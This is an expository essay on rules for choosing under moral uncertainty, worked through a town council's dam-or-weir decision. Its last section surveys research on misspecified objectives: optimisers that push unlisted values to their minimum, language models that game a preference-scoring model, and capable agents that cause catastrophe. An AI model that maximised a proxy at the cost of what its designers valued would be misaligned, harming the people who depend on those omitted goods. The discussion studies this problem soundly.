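My Favourite Theory is the rule that an agent should follow the moral theory she finds most credible. The council has a credence of 0.6 in the welfare theory, so it builds the dam, and the eviction theory has no influence. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that the rule gives consistent advice over time and never requires comparing the stakes on different theories. They thought its main rivals either lead an agent through a series of choices that leaves her worse off or depend on comparisons that nobody knows how to make.

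Suppose an agent's favourite theory permits both A and B, but another theory she takes seriously forbids B. The simple rule of following her favourite theory allows her to choose B, although A carries no moral risk. In Gustafsson and Torpman's version, the agent therefore consults the next most credible theory whenever her favourite permits more than one option.

MacAskill and colleagues think the way the rule counts theories is a deeper problem. Suppose the council learns that its welfare theory comes in three versions, which agree about the valley but differ slightly over people not yet born. If it splits its 0.6 credence evenly between them, each version gets 0.2. The eviction theory, at 0.3, becomes the favourite and the council builds the weir, although it has learned nothing that counts against the dam.

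Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories are versions of the same one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. This rules out arbitrary splitting, but hardly any real theories meet this condition. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Tracy, who is almost certain that benefits to worse-off people matter more but doesn't know exactly how much more. She has a credence of 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of this view and 2 per cent in utilitarianism. All 98 versions rank an equal distribution above a slightly larger but unequal one. Her favourite theory is utilitarianism, so the rule requires her to choose the unequal distribution.

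My Favourite Option avoids this by having the agent choose whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Tracy then chooses equality. The council still chooses the dam, which has a 0.6 chance of being right against 0.3 for the weir, and splitting the welfare theory makes no difference.

Neither rule accounts for how wrong an option might be. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is as likely to matter morally as not. One of her options is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. For a second option, the reverse is true. The third is slightly wrong either way. Both rules exclude the third option because it has no chance of being permissible, though only it avoids the risk of a grave wrong. The council would run the same kind of risk, since both rules would still select the dam if eviction were a hundred times as wrong.

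### Weighing by what is at stake

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes account of both credence and stakes. On the welfare theory, the dam is 20 points better than the weir, which counts for 0.6 × 20 = 12 points in the dam's favour. On the eviction theory, the weir is 30 points better, which counts for 0.3 × 30 = 9 points in the weir's favour. The dam therefore leads by 3 points.

The main argument for this rule is that averaging by probability is the standard way to handle every other kind of uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if each is necessarily true or necessarily false, because the same goes for mathematical claims. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of pi should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. They also imagine Sophie, who is sure that eating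 an animal that is a person would be wrong but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to settle that before deciding what to eat.

The analogy doesn't commit the council to giving a 10-point loss the same weight as a 10-point gain. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a more cautious rule, as long as the same caution is right when the facts are uncertain. The rule does require scores on different theories to use the same unit, and it also needs some answer to fanaticism.

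### Whether a point means the same on both theories

A moral theory that assigns numbers to options usually fixes only the ratios between their differences. On the eviction theory, the gap between the dam and waiting is twice the gap between waiting and the weir. Scores of 40 for the dam, 60 for waiting and 70 for the weir fit this, but so do 80, 120 and 140. With the doubled scores, the dam's total would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 84 and the weir's would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 140 = 90, so the council would build the weir. Multiplying the original scores by any number greater than 4/3 has the same effect. The choice of the dam therefore depends on an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how much is at stake on one theory compared with the other.

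Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that no principled method can supply such comparisons. ("MITE" stands for maximising intertheoretic expectation, his name for the rule.) His main example is an agent who is certain that only happiness matters, but unsure whether to rank worlds by total or average happiness. She can raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion, but this would halve average happiness, which is currently x. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion × x to 12 billion × x, a gain of 6 billion × x, and the average would fall by x/2.

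If she uses these figures as they stand, she must increase the population unless she thinks the average view is at least 12 billion times as likely as the total view. She could multiply the average view's scores by some large number. The average view would then prevail when the possible increase in population was small, and the total view when it was large. But the multiplier would determine where the switch happened, and nothing in either view favours one multiplier over another.

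Andrew Sepielli once proposed using cases where two theories agree to set a common unit between them. Suppose two theories agree that A is better than B and B better than C, and also agree on the ratio between the two gaps. The agent can then give A, B and C the same scores on both theories and work out the other scores from there. The total and average views agree that, in worlds with one inhabitant, happiness of 10 is better than 4, which is better than 2, and that the first gap is three times the second. They also agree on this ratio for worlds with two inhabitants at those levels. If the one-person worlds score 10, 4 and 2 on both views, the two-person worlds score 20, 8 and 4 on the total view but 10, 4 and 2 on the average view. Starting from the two-person worlds instead would make their scores the same on both views, but the one-person scores would then differ. Hedden concludes that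 the method is inconsistent, and Sepielli has since disavowed it.

The council's theories are an easier case. They give identical scores to any scheme that moves nobody out, because the eviction theory consists of the welfare theory plus one further wrong. The council therefore gets the same answer whichever schemes it uses to set the scale. It also didn't have to guess the eviction theory's scale, because it built the theory by adding a row to its ledger and scored that row by asking how strong an objection would remain after full compensation. If it had found the theory in a book and had to guess the scale, a critic could fairly object that agreement on ratios doesn't prove that welfare matters equally on both theories.

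MacAskill and colleagues argue that intertheoretic comparisons are often meaningful, and they defend a universal scale. On this view, degrees of choiceworthiness exist independently of any moral theory, much as degrees of mass exist independently of any theory of physics. Two astronomers can disagree about a star's mass and still mean the same thing by a kilogram. Similarly, two moral theories can assign different degrees of choiceworthiness to the same act in the same units. This explains how a comparison could be true, but not where a given theory's scores fall on the scale. An agent torn between total and average happiness would still have to choose the multiplier that puts the two theories' scores on that scale.

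Some philosophers instead look for links between choiceworthiness and other moral ideas, such as blame. If two theories assign equal blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against it are equally strong on both. But as Hedden points out, one theory might imply that nobody is blameworthy because nobody has free will, which would show nothing about how bad the act was.

Jacob Ross and Stefan Riedener start from the choices that would be reasonable under uncertainty and derive the comparison from them. In Ross's example, a diner chooses between veal and a vegetarian wrap, and is torn between Peter Singer's view and the traditional one. Claiming that the choice matters a hundred times more on Singer's view partly means that she should choose the wrap once her credence in his view exceeds about 1 per cent. The councillors could similarly ask how confident in the eviction theory they would need to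 be before they preferred the weir, if they had no other theories in mind. An answer of 40 per cent matches the scores in their table, while 25 per cent implies that they should double the eviction theory's scores. They would then build the weir, because their actual credence in the eviction theory is a third of what they give the two named theories together.

Hedden objects that this is circular if the rule is meant to tell people how to choose under moral uncertainty, because it starts from judgements about that. It could still help an agent make a few firm judgements consistent with the rest, but he has almost no such judgements and suspects most people are the same. The councillors might do better than he expects, because they can discuss a particular valley instead of population ethics in the abstract. But if their answers ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, the method would give them no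 usable scale.

Hedden seems right to doubt that the total and average views can be compared, but his scepticism seems too sweeping for theories that share most of their content. Even his opponents concede that some comparisons fail. MacAskill and colleagues, for example, see no intuitive answer to whether the stakes of killing one person to save fifty are higher on a theory of rights or on utilitarianism. An agent divided between those theories needs a rule that doesn't depend on the answer.

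### Giving each theory an equal say

Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available option as equally good and its worst as equally bad. If the council sets these at 1 and 0, the dam, the weir and waiting score 1, 0.5 and 0 on the welfare theory and 0, 1 and 0.67 on the eviction theory. With credences of 0.6 in the welfare theory and 0.3 in the eviction theory, the weighted scores are 0.6 for the dam, 0.6 for the weir (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) and 0.2 for waiting, so the dam and the weir tie.

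Hedden objects that Lockhart's rule prevents any choice from mattering more on one theory than on another. Suppose someone could create ten billion people on another planet whose lives would be worse than ours only by the equivalent of a hangnail. The rule requires her to treat this choice as equally important whether total or average happiness is what counts. A defender can reply that the rule is meant only to give each theory equal influence on the decision, not to measure the real stakes, which may be unknowable.

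MacAskill and colleagues accept the aim of an equal say but think Lockhart's method fails to achieve it. Lockhart uses only the best and worst scores on each theory, whereas they equalise the variance, a measure of how far all of a theory's scores lie from their average. The agent subtracts the theory's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The welfare scores average 80, with a standard deviation of about 16.3, and the eviction scores average 56.7, with a standard deviation of about 12.5.

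| | Dam | Weir | Year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory, rescaled | 1.225 | 0 | −1.225 |
| Eviction theory, rescaled | −1.336 | 1.069 | 0.267 |
| Total, weighted by credence | 0.334 | 0.321 | −0.655 |

The dam wins by 0.013, which is close to a tie. This calculation is a simplification, because MacAskill and colleagues equalise variance over all possible options and the table uses only the three on the council's agenda. The simplified version is menu-dependent, so the result can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an engineer proposes a vast dam that would clear the whole valley, scoring 100 on the welfare theory and −200 on the eviction theory. Adding it stretches the eviction theory's range so far that the 30-point gap between the ordinary dam and the weir has little effect on the result, and the ordinary dam's lead grows from 0.013 to 0.64. Normalising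 over all possible options keeps the scale fixed from one meeting to the next, but it requires deciding what those options are and how much each should count, which the council has no obvious way to do.

### Theories that only rank

Some theories only rank options, so they have no differences in value to equalise. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics is one. On his view murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which of the two gaps is larger. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of available options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. For each option, the agent multiplies its score on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results.

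They illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is confident that the defendant is innocent but knows that a mob will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She could convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Credence | Ranking | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict | −2 | 0 | 2 |
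| Weighted total | | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

Julia would convict an innocent man under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, because the theory with the highest credence ranks convicting first. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

Another family of voting methods selects any option that beats each of the others in head-to-head contests. These methods also choose the retrial, but unlike the Borda rule, they can respond perversely to new arguments. MacAskill and colleagues construct a case in which a military commander with five moral views raises her credence in one of them from 1/16 to 1/4, and the method then switches to a plan that this view ranks below the original one.

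The dam's Borda scores are 2 on the welfare theory and −2 on the eviction theory, for a total of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.6. The weir scores 0 and 2, which also gives 0.6, while waiting totals −1.2. The council can break the tie by adding an inferior option to the agenda. Adding a second dam design that is slightly worse than the first on both theories raises the original dam to 1.5 and lowers the weir to 0.3. If the council adds a slightly worse weir instead, the original weir wins by 1.5 to 0.9.

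Economists have long made this objection to the Borda rule, which violates Kenneth Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on which others are available. Maskin, in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, replies that the condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He shows that the Borda rule is the only rule that meets a weaker condition along with several axioms that nearly all voting rules satisfy. By analogy, the number of options that a theory ranks between the dam and the weir could be a rough sign of how far apart they are on that theory. That seems reasonable when the options are varied, but a near-copy of the dam provides no information about how much better the dam is than the weir.

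Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, also objects that the rule seems to turn mere rankings into quantities. Julia's scores of 2, 0 and −2 treat the step from best to middle as equal to the step from middle to worst, although the theories were supposed to include no facts about the size of either step. MacAskill and colleagues could answer that equal steps are only a neutral default when there is no information about their size, but the council does have such information, and the Borda rule ignores it.

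Some theories don't even rank all the options against each other. On a theory that leaves room for personal projects, a woman may keep $1,000 or give it to charity, but if she gives it, she should send it online instead of by slower post. Keeping the money is then neither better nor worse than either way of giving, although giving online is better than giving by post. Hedden points out that no single number for keeping the money can represent this, so such a theory doesn't fit the expected-value framework. It doesn't fit the Borda rule either, unless someone first forces the three options into an order.

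### When the decisions come in series

Gustafsson has since changed his mind about the rule that he and Torpman defended. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that the rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. He extends the objection to other approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparison, including My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalisation.

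A simple case shows how this can happen with My Favourite Option. Suppose a council divides its credence equally between three theories and votes three times on whether to build on a site. Each time, building is 1 point better than not building on two of the theories and 10 points worse on the third, and the theory on which it is worse is different for each vote. The council builds all three times, because building always has a two-thirds chance of being right. On each theory, the council gains 1 point twice and loses 10 points once, so it ends up 8 points worse off than if it had built nothing. This loss is measured on each theory's own scale, so it doesn't depend on any comparison between theories. Because each vote has only two options, the Borda rule and equalising variance separately for each vote give the same results.

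One reply is that the council should choose between whole plans. All three theories rank building nothing above building everything, so none of these rules would select the worse plan if the council considered all three votes together. MacAskill and colleagues treat whether agents should look ahead in this way as a separate question from how they should handle moral uncertainty. But a council can't foresee every vote it will take. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem without foresight if the theories share a unit, because a 10-point loss outweighs two 1-point gains on the first vote. That is a good reason to use intertheoretic comparisons, but only for an agent who has them.

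### Bargaining and dividing

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored a different approach, in which the agent imagines a representative for each theory and asks what the representatives would agree to. John Nash's bargaining solution starts from a fallback, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. It excludes any option that leaves a party worse off than the fallback, then selects the remaining option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the fallback. In the moral version, the agent raises each theory's gain to a power that reflects her credence in that theory. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a positive constant changes every product by the same factor, so the choice stays the same and the theories don't need a common unit.

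If the council will wait a year unless the representatives agree, the dam is 100 − 60 = 40 points better than waiting for the welfare representative but 60 − 40 = 20 points worse for the eviction representative, who therefore refuses it. The weir is better than waiting for both, by 20 and 10 points respectively, so they accept it and the council builds it. At the council's credences, the result is the same if the representatives can also agree to a lottery between the dam and the weir.

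The eviction representative could have vetoed a certain dam even if the council's credence in the eviction theory were one in a hundred, which seems far too much power for a theory the council would then barely believe. The result also depends on the fallback. Suppose that failure to agree would leave the town open to a flood that scores −100 on both theories. The gains are then 200 and 140 for the dam and 180 and 170 for the weir. The two theories have two-thirds and one-third of the credence that the council gives to them together, so the weighted products are

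Dam: 200^(2/3) × 140^(1/3) ≈ 177.6

Weir: 180^(2/3) × 170^(1/3) ≈ 176.6

and the dam narrowly wins. Waiting is a natural fallback for the council because it is what happens if the councillors can't agree. It is less clear why the consequences of a deadlock between councillors should determine how one agent resolves her own doubts.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the moral parliament, which gives each theory delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates can make deals before they vote. In a plain majority vote, 60 delegates for welfare would always outvote 30 for eviction. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, even though the most popular option actually wins.

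Without a deal, the council's delegates would expect a two-thirds chance of the dam and a one-third chance of the weir, worth about 93 points on the welfare theory and 50 on the eviction theory. A guaranteed weir is worth 80 and 70. The welfare delegates would lose about 13 points by agreeing to it and the eviction delegates would gain 20, so a deal is possible only if the eviction delegates can give way on something else, such as next year's school budget. Trading across issues gives each theory the most influence on the decisions that matter most by its standards. But the parliament is a metaphor until someone specifies the bargaining rules, and those rules can decide the outcome, as Nash's fallback shows.

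An agent can also divide her resources between theories and spend each theory's share as it recommends. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner with a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that puts family first. Giving her winnings to a malaria charity scores 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the family theory, while giving them to relatives scores 10 and 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, compared with 40 for the relatives. If she divided the money by credence, she would give 40 per cent to the charity and 60 per cent to her relatives. If value is proportional to money, the expected choiceworthiness of this split is only 0.4 × 424 + 0.6 × 40 ≈ 194.

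Someone who distrusts those scores may think the loss is worth accepting to get a division that no single theory can dominate. But the method works only when the resources are divisible and spending one share doesn't undo what the other pays for. The council can't build two-thirds of a dam, and it might spend the welfare theory's share of the budget clearing the valley that the eviction theory's share was meant to protect.

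| Rule | Result for the council | What the council has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Dam | A way of counting theories |
| My Favourite Option | Dam | The permissible options on each theory |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Dam 72, weir 69, wait 54 | Scores in a common unit |
| Equal range | Dam 0.6, weir 0.6, wait 0.2 | Scores on each theory's own scale |
| Equal variance (three options) | Dam 0.334, weir 0.321, wait −0.655 | Own-scale scores and a set of options to normalise over |
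| Borda rule | Dam 0.6, weir 0.6, wait −1.2 | A ranking on each theory |
| Nash bargaining | Weir, if waiting is the fallback | Own-scale scores and a fallback |
| Moral parliament | Dam, unless the delegates trade votes | Bargaining rules and other decisions to trade |
| Dividing resources | No answer | A divisible budget |

MacAskill and colleagues recommend matching the rule to the information available, with expected choiceworthiness as the default and the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. That seems sensible, and it supports the dam here because the council's two theories share a row and therefore a common unit. Without that unit, the council would have almost no case for choosing the dam over the weir, as the near-ties elsewhere in the table show.

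### Weighing considerations in place of theories

An agent who starts with a list of considerations may wonder why she needs moral theories at all. MacAskill and colleagues note that the "theories" in their framework can stand for single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) goes further, proposing that an agent distribute her credence among moral hypotheses too limited to count as theories and use it to maximise expected value.

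The council could do something similar by asking how many points the wrong of eviction should subtract from the dam's score. Two-thirds of the credence it gives to its two theories supports an answer of 0 and one-third supports 60, so the average is 20. The weir's penalty is a sixth as large, or about 3.3. Subtracting these penalties from the welfare scores gives 80 for the dam and 76.7 for the weir. The dam still wins because these are the earlier totals of 72 and 69, both divided by 0.9.

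The new bookkeeping makes it easier to express intermediate views. A councillor may think that eviction is probably wrong in itself but not as wrong as 60 points suggests, and she can spread her credence over 10, 30 and 50 without inventing a moral theory for each. It also means the councillors only need to agree on whether the average penalty is below 24 points, because the dam stays ahead if it is.

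Carr presents her method as a way to avoid intertheoretic comparison. In a reply, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, Ron Aboodi argues that it doesn't solve the problem of justification, though he thinks the method can still be put into practice. The council's case supports his objection. The council still has to explain why clearing the valley should count as much as 60 points' worth of lost harvests and flood damage, and calling this a comparison between considerations instead of theories doesn't explain it.

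In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) looks for the explanation in the theories' content. His content-based approach draws the principles for comparing and combining theories from that content, including the deeper claims that underlie the theories' value judgements. Suppose the council believes that eviction is wrong because it takes away people's control over their homes, and already counts some control over one's life as part of welfare. It could then use the value of control as a basis for comparing the two rows. If eviction were wrong only because a sacred text forbade it, the council would have no such basis and might have to combine the theories in another way. The reason the council wrote beside its eviction row therefore helps it weigh the row as well as spot exceptions.

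Makins keeps the theories but changes where the scores come from. He calls the view that moral uncertainty should work like factual uncertainty the Analogical View, and identifies three problems with its standard form: many theories don't assign suitable numbers to options, different theories have no common unit, and theories with huge stakes outweigh the rest. He traces all three to asking how much value a theory assigns to an option. He proposes that an agent instead ask how much she would desire the option, supposing the theory were true.

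A believer in the Ten Commandments can answer that question even though the commandments contain no numbers. Since all the answers measure one person's desires, they share a unit. A theory with astronomical stakes need not outweigh the others, because the agent may not care about what it recommends in proportion to those stakes. For example, a councillor might want the dam by a margin of 10 supposing that only welfare counts, and the weir by a margin of 25 supposing that eviction is wrong in itself. If her credence is 0.6 in the first view and 0.3 in the second, she should support the weir, because 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 is more than 0.6 × 10 = 6.

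Makins intends these desires to reflect a compromise between moral commitment and self-interest, which fits the idea that decision theory is about pursuing one's own ends. This is a serious weakness for a public body. A councillor who owns land below the dam might want the dam even when she supposes that eviction is gravely wrong, and the method would count her answer without adjustment. The council could ask its members to answer only as conscientious officials, but they would then be answering "How much should I want this, if the theory is true?", which is very close to the question about choiceworthiness that Makins hoped to replace.

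### Considerations that change each other's weight

The totals so far assume that the council can score each row separately and add up the results. MacAskill and colleagues warn that moral issues interact, so an argument that introduces one uncertainty at a time can mislead. According to one familiar argument, people with even a small credence in the moral importance of animals should give up meat, since they lose little by doing so. However, someone who takes animals seriously should probably also give some credence to the view that creating animals with happy lives is good. Farming that produces such lives might then count in favour of eating meat. The second view affects the choice only once the first is considered, so an agent who considers them separately will miss the connection.

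The council could make the same mistake. Suppose that floods would drive some downstream households from their homes if the council built the weir, but not if it built the dam. A councillor asks whether allowing people to lose their homes is as bad as forcing them out. If only welfare counts, the answer makes no difference, because the welfare row already covers what those households would lose. If eviction is wrong in itself, the answer could switch the eviction theory's preference from the weir to the dam. For example, if allowing these losses added 45 points to the weir's penalty of 10, the weir would score 80 − 55 = 25 on that theory, against 40 for the dam.

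If the council divided its credence in the eviction theory equally between the two answers, the dam would keep its 72 points. The weir's score would fall to 0.6 × 80 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.15 × 25 = 62.25, so the dam's lead would grow from 3 points to almost 10. The council would have missed this change if it had dismissed the question because it made no difference on the welfare theory.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no moral questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The council can limit the work by looking for questions about the scope of a row already on its list, such as who counts as evicted, who does the evicting, and whether consent or an earlier promise changes the wrong. It should score those rows together and treat the others as separate until someone gives a reason not to.

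The practical setting can also affect how much weight a theory's verdict should get. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that an AI system should not simply apply credences that people expressed about simplified dilemmas. The system's limited computing power, its uncertainty about remote consequences or the novelty of the situation may make one theory's evaluation less reliable than another's. They allow the resulting adjustment to a theory's weight to differ between options as well as between theories.

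One example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, has a credence of 0.6. Under a second theory, which has a credence of 0.4, the robot should follow a rule to save lives where the rule applies and calculate consequences where it doesn't. Both theories rank saving the insulin higher.

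| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Score on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score on the mixed theory | 4 | 3 |
| Total with the original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Credences adjusted for limited computing power | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Total with the adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

FROBO can't calculate consequences reliably, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind each calculation by 0.1, then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories depend on calculation, so their balance stays the same. For the right room, the mixed theory relies on its rule, so it gains most of the credence. FROBO therefore goes right, although the left room is better on both theories. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an option that is better than another on every theory to be better overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that the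 violation is possible for a broad class of decision rules, including expected choiceworthiness, whenever the credences can vary freely enough with context.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses in the combined data, and they don't regard it as a defect. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that methods that ignore context when combining theories are too limited.

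The comparison can support the opposite conclusion. At Berkeley, the combined figures were misleading because they mixed the departments in different proportions for men and women. FROBO's adjusted totals likewise mix the two theories in different proportions for the two rooms. It is also hard to see how act utilitarianism could be more likely to be true in one room than in the other. The reliability of FROBO's estimates does vary between the rooms, but that is uncertainty about facts. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents should use either of the adjustment formulas they study.

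The council would face this problem if it had good harvest forecasts for the weir and poor ones for the dam. Poor forecasts for the dam are no evidence that welfare matters less, so the council should use the same credences for every option. It should instead widen the range of harvests it considers possible for the dam and recalculate the dam's average welfare score. If it halved its credence in the welfare theory for the dam alone and rescaled, the dam would score 70 and the weir 76.7, and the council would build the weir.

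## What maximising does to values left off the list

The council has been choosing between three existing schemes. The dam may be better or worse than the weir for a good that isn't in the ledger, but nobody has designed it to be worse. Now suppose the council asks an engineer to keep adjusting the dam until its score is as high as possible. Whenever an unlisted good uses something that a listed good could use instead, the engineer can raise the score by diverting it to the listed good, and will keep doing so.

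### Competition for the same resources

Suppose the river supplies ten units of water. The council sends x units to the fields, which are in its ledger, and leaves y units in the river for the fish, which nobody has thought to list. Each use is worth the square root of the water it gets, so the first unit does the most good and later units do less:

V = √x + √y, where x + y = 10

At present the fields get 4 units and the river keeps 6.

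| Fields (x) | River (y) | Listed value (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving one unit to the fields helps slightly, and moving a second cancels the gain. After that the town is worse off than when it started. The last unit alone accounts for 0.84 of the loss from the peak, nearly two-thirds of it. The listed value rises at every step, so the council, going by its own figures, has no reason to stop.

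Maximising the listed values reduces an unlisted one only when they compete. Sending more water to the fields, for example, would also help the shade trees along the irrigation canals, even if the trees were left off the list. The discussion of the online post *On the fragility of values* includes the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large quantities although nobody is trying to maximise it.

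### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. "Human" and "robot" stand for any designer and any AI agent. They assume that:

- the human's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises;
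- resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them;
- each attribute has a minimum level;
- the robot's objective rises with every listed attribute and ignores the rest;
- the robot improves its score gradually and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest score available.

Utility, the resource constraint and the robot's objective must also be continuous, meaning that they have no sudden jumps.

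Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute and score higher. This isn't always a disaster. In the river example, the minimum is zero, and true value can't fall below 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete objective will push utility to or below any given level, provided an unlisted attribute can fall far enough and a further condition holds. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. They also prove that if this condition does not hold, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete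 objective.

To see an unlimited loss, let y measure the river's health, which can go below zero as the water becomes poisonous, and let

V = −(½)ˣ − (½)ʸ, where x + y = 10

At x = 5 and y = 5, V is −0.06. It falls to about −32 at x = 15 and y = −5, and to about −1,024 at x = 20 and y = −10. Raising x from 5 to 20 improves the fields' part of the total by only 0.03. Diminishing returns of this kind are enough for the theorem to hold if the attributes' utilities and costs add up and the cost of increasing an attribute never gets close to zero.

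The guarantee fails when returns are constant. If V = x + y, V is 10 however the council divides the water. If V = x + 2y, maximising x still does unlimited damage as y falls, but maximising y does unlimited good, so the outcome depends on which of the two the council left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers list only revenue and engagement. As the system maximises these two, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens for every other pair. If none of the four can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximising revenue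 plus engagement gives 7.07 of each and zero of the other two, a total of 14.1.

Developers of language models have seen a similar rise and fall in practice. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they train a model to score well with a second model, which predicts human preferences. Up to a point this makes the answers more useful, but further training makes them less useful even as the scores continue to improve. One symptom was that early chat models constantly used stock phrases such as "Certainly!". The rise and fall fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because the scoring model also makes ordinary estimation errors, which could produce the same pattern even if no value had been left out.

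### What the two remedies require

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to make the robot hold every unlisted attribute at its starting level. If the robot's objective correctly values the listed attributes when the others are at those levels, any gain in its score is an equal gain in utility. The river would keep its 6 units, so the fields would keep their 4. The council would avoid the large loss at 10 and 0 but miss the small improvement at 5 and 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

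Their other remedy lets the human change the objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, since a robot could destroy much of an unlisted good for a trivial gain before anyone reacted. They therefore also assume that the robot doesn't waste resources and gives up unlisted goods only to benefit listed ones. Under that assumption, the human should list the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. With 4 units in the fields and 6 in the river, a little more water is worth about 0.25 per unit in the fields and 0.20 in the river, so the council should list the fields. At 5 units each, extra water is worth the same in both places, and the council should stop.

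To follow that advice, the human must know how much the omitted attributes matter. In the model, she knows this but can't write all of them into the objective. A council that has never thought of the fish can't tell that it should stop at 5. It would need some other sign of trouble, such as complaints from the fishermen, before the river ran dry.

### Lists that fail in other ways

A maximising agent needs the right trade-offs between goods as well as a complete list of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on each. Buying better ingredients raises satisfaction but leaves money for fewer meals. Under some mistaken trade-offs between the two goals, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction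 completely.

The council could still make this mistake after adding the fish to its ledger. If it awards 1.1 points for each unit of water in the fields and 1 point for each unit in the river, the total is highest when the fields get all ten units and the fish get none. This happens because every unit in the river has the same score, even though the last unit left there matters far more than the sixth.

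An extra row can also do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a goal with a very large reward, M, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of just M/20 for staying in an intermediate state, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying there forever than by going on to the goal. Similarly, a council that awarded points for miles of canal could keep digging after the canals had stopped watering anything.

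Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe an objective's shortcomings as missing information rather than missing attributes. They consider fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes, and measure in bits how much such an objective conveys about what its designer wants. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. They define a catastrophe as a result well below what the designer could expect from an agent that knew nothing. An untrained robot would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent one with a random objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as stopping at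 x = 5 does for the river.

These results hold only under certain conditions, which many ordinary choices don't meet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an imperfect measure need not become harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the result worse. The effects depend on the measure, the available choices and the setting. But a measure's good record is limited evidence that it is safe to maximise. If towns with more irrigated land have usually been happier, the council can infer little from this about a town that irrigates with the last of its river.

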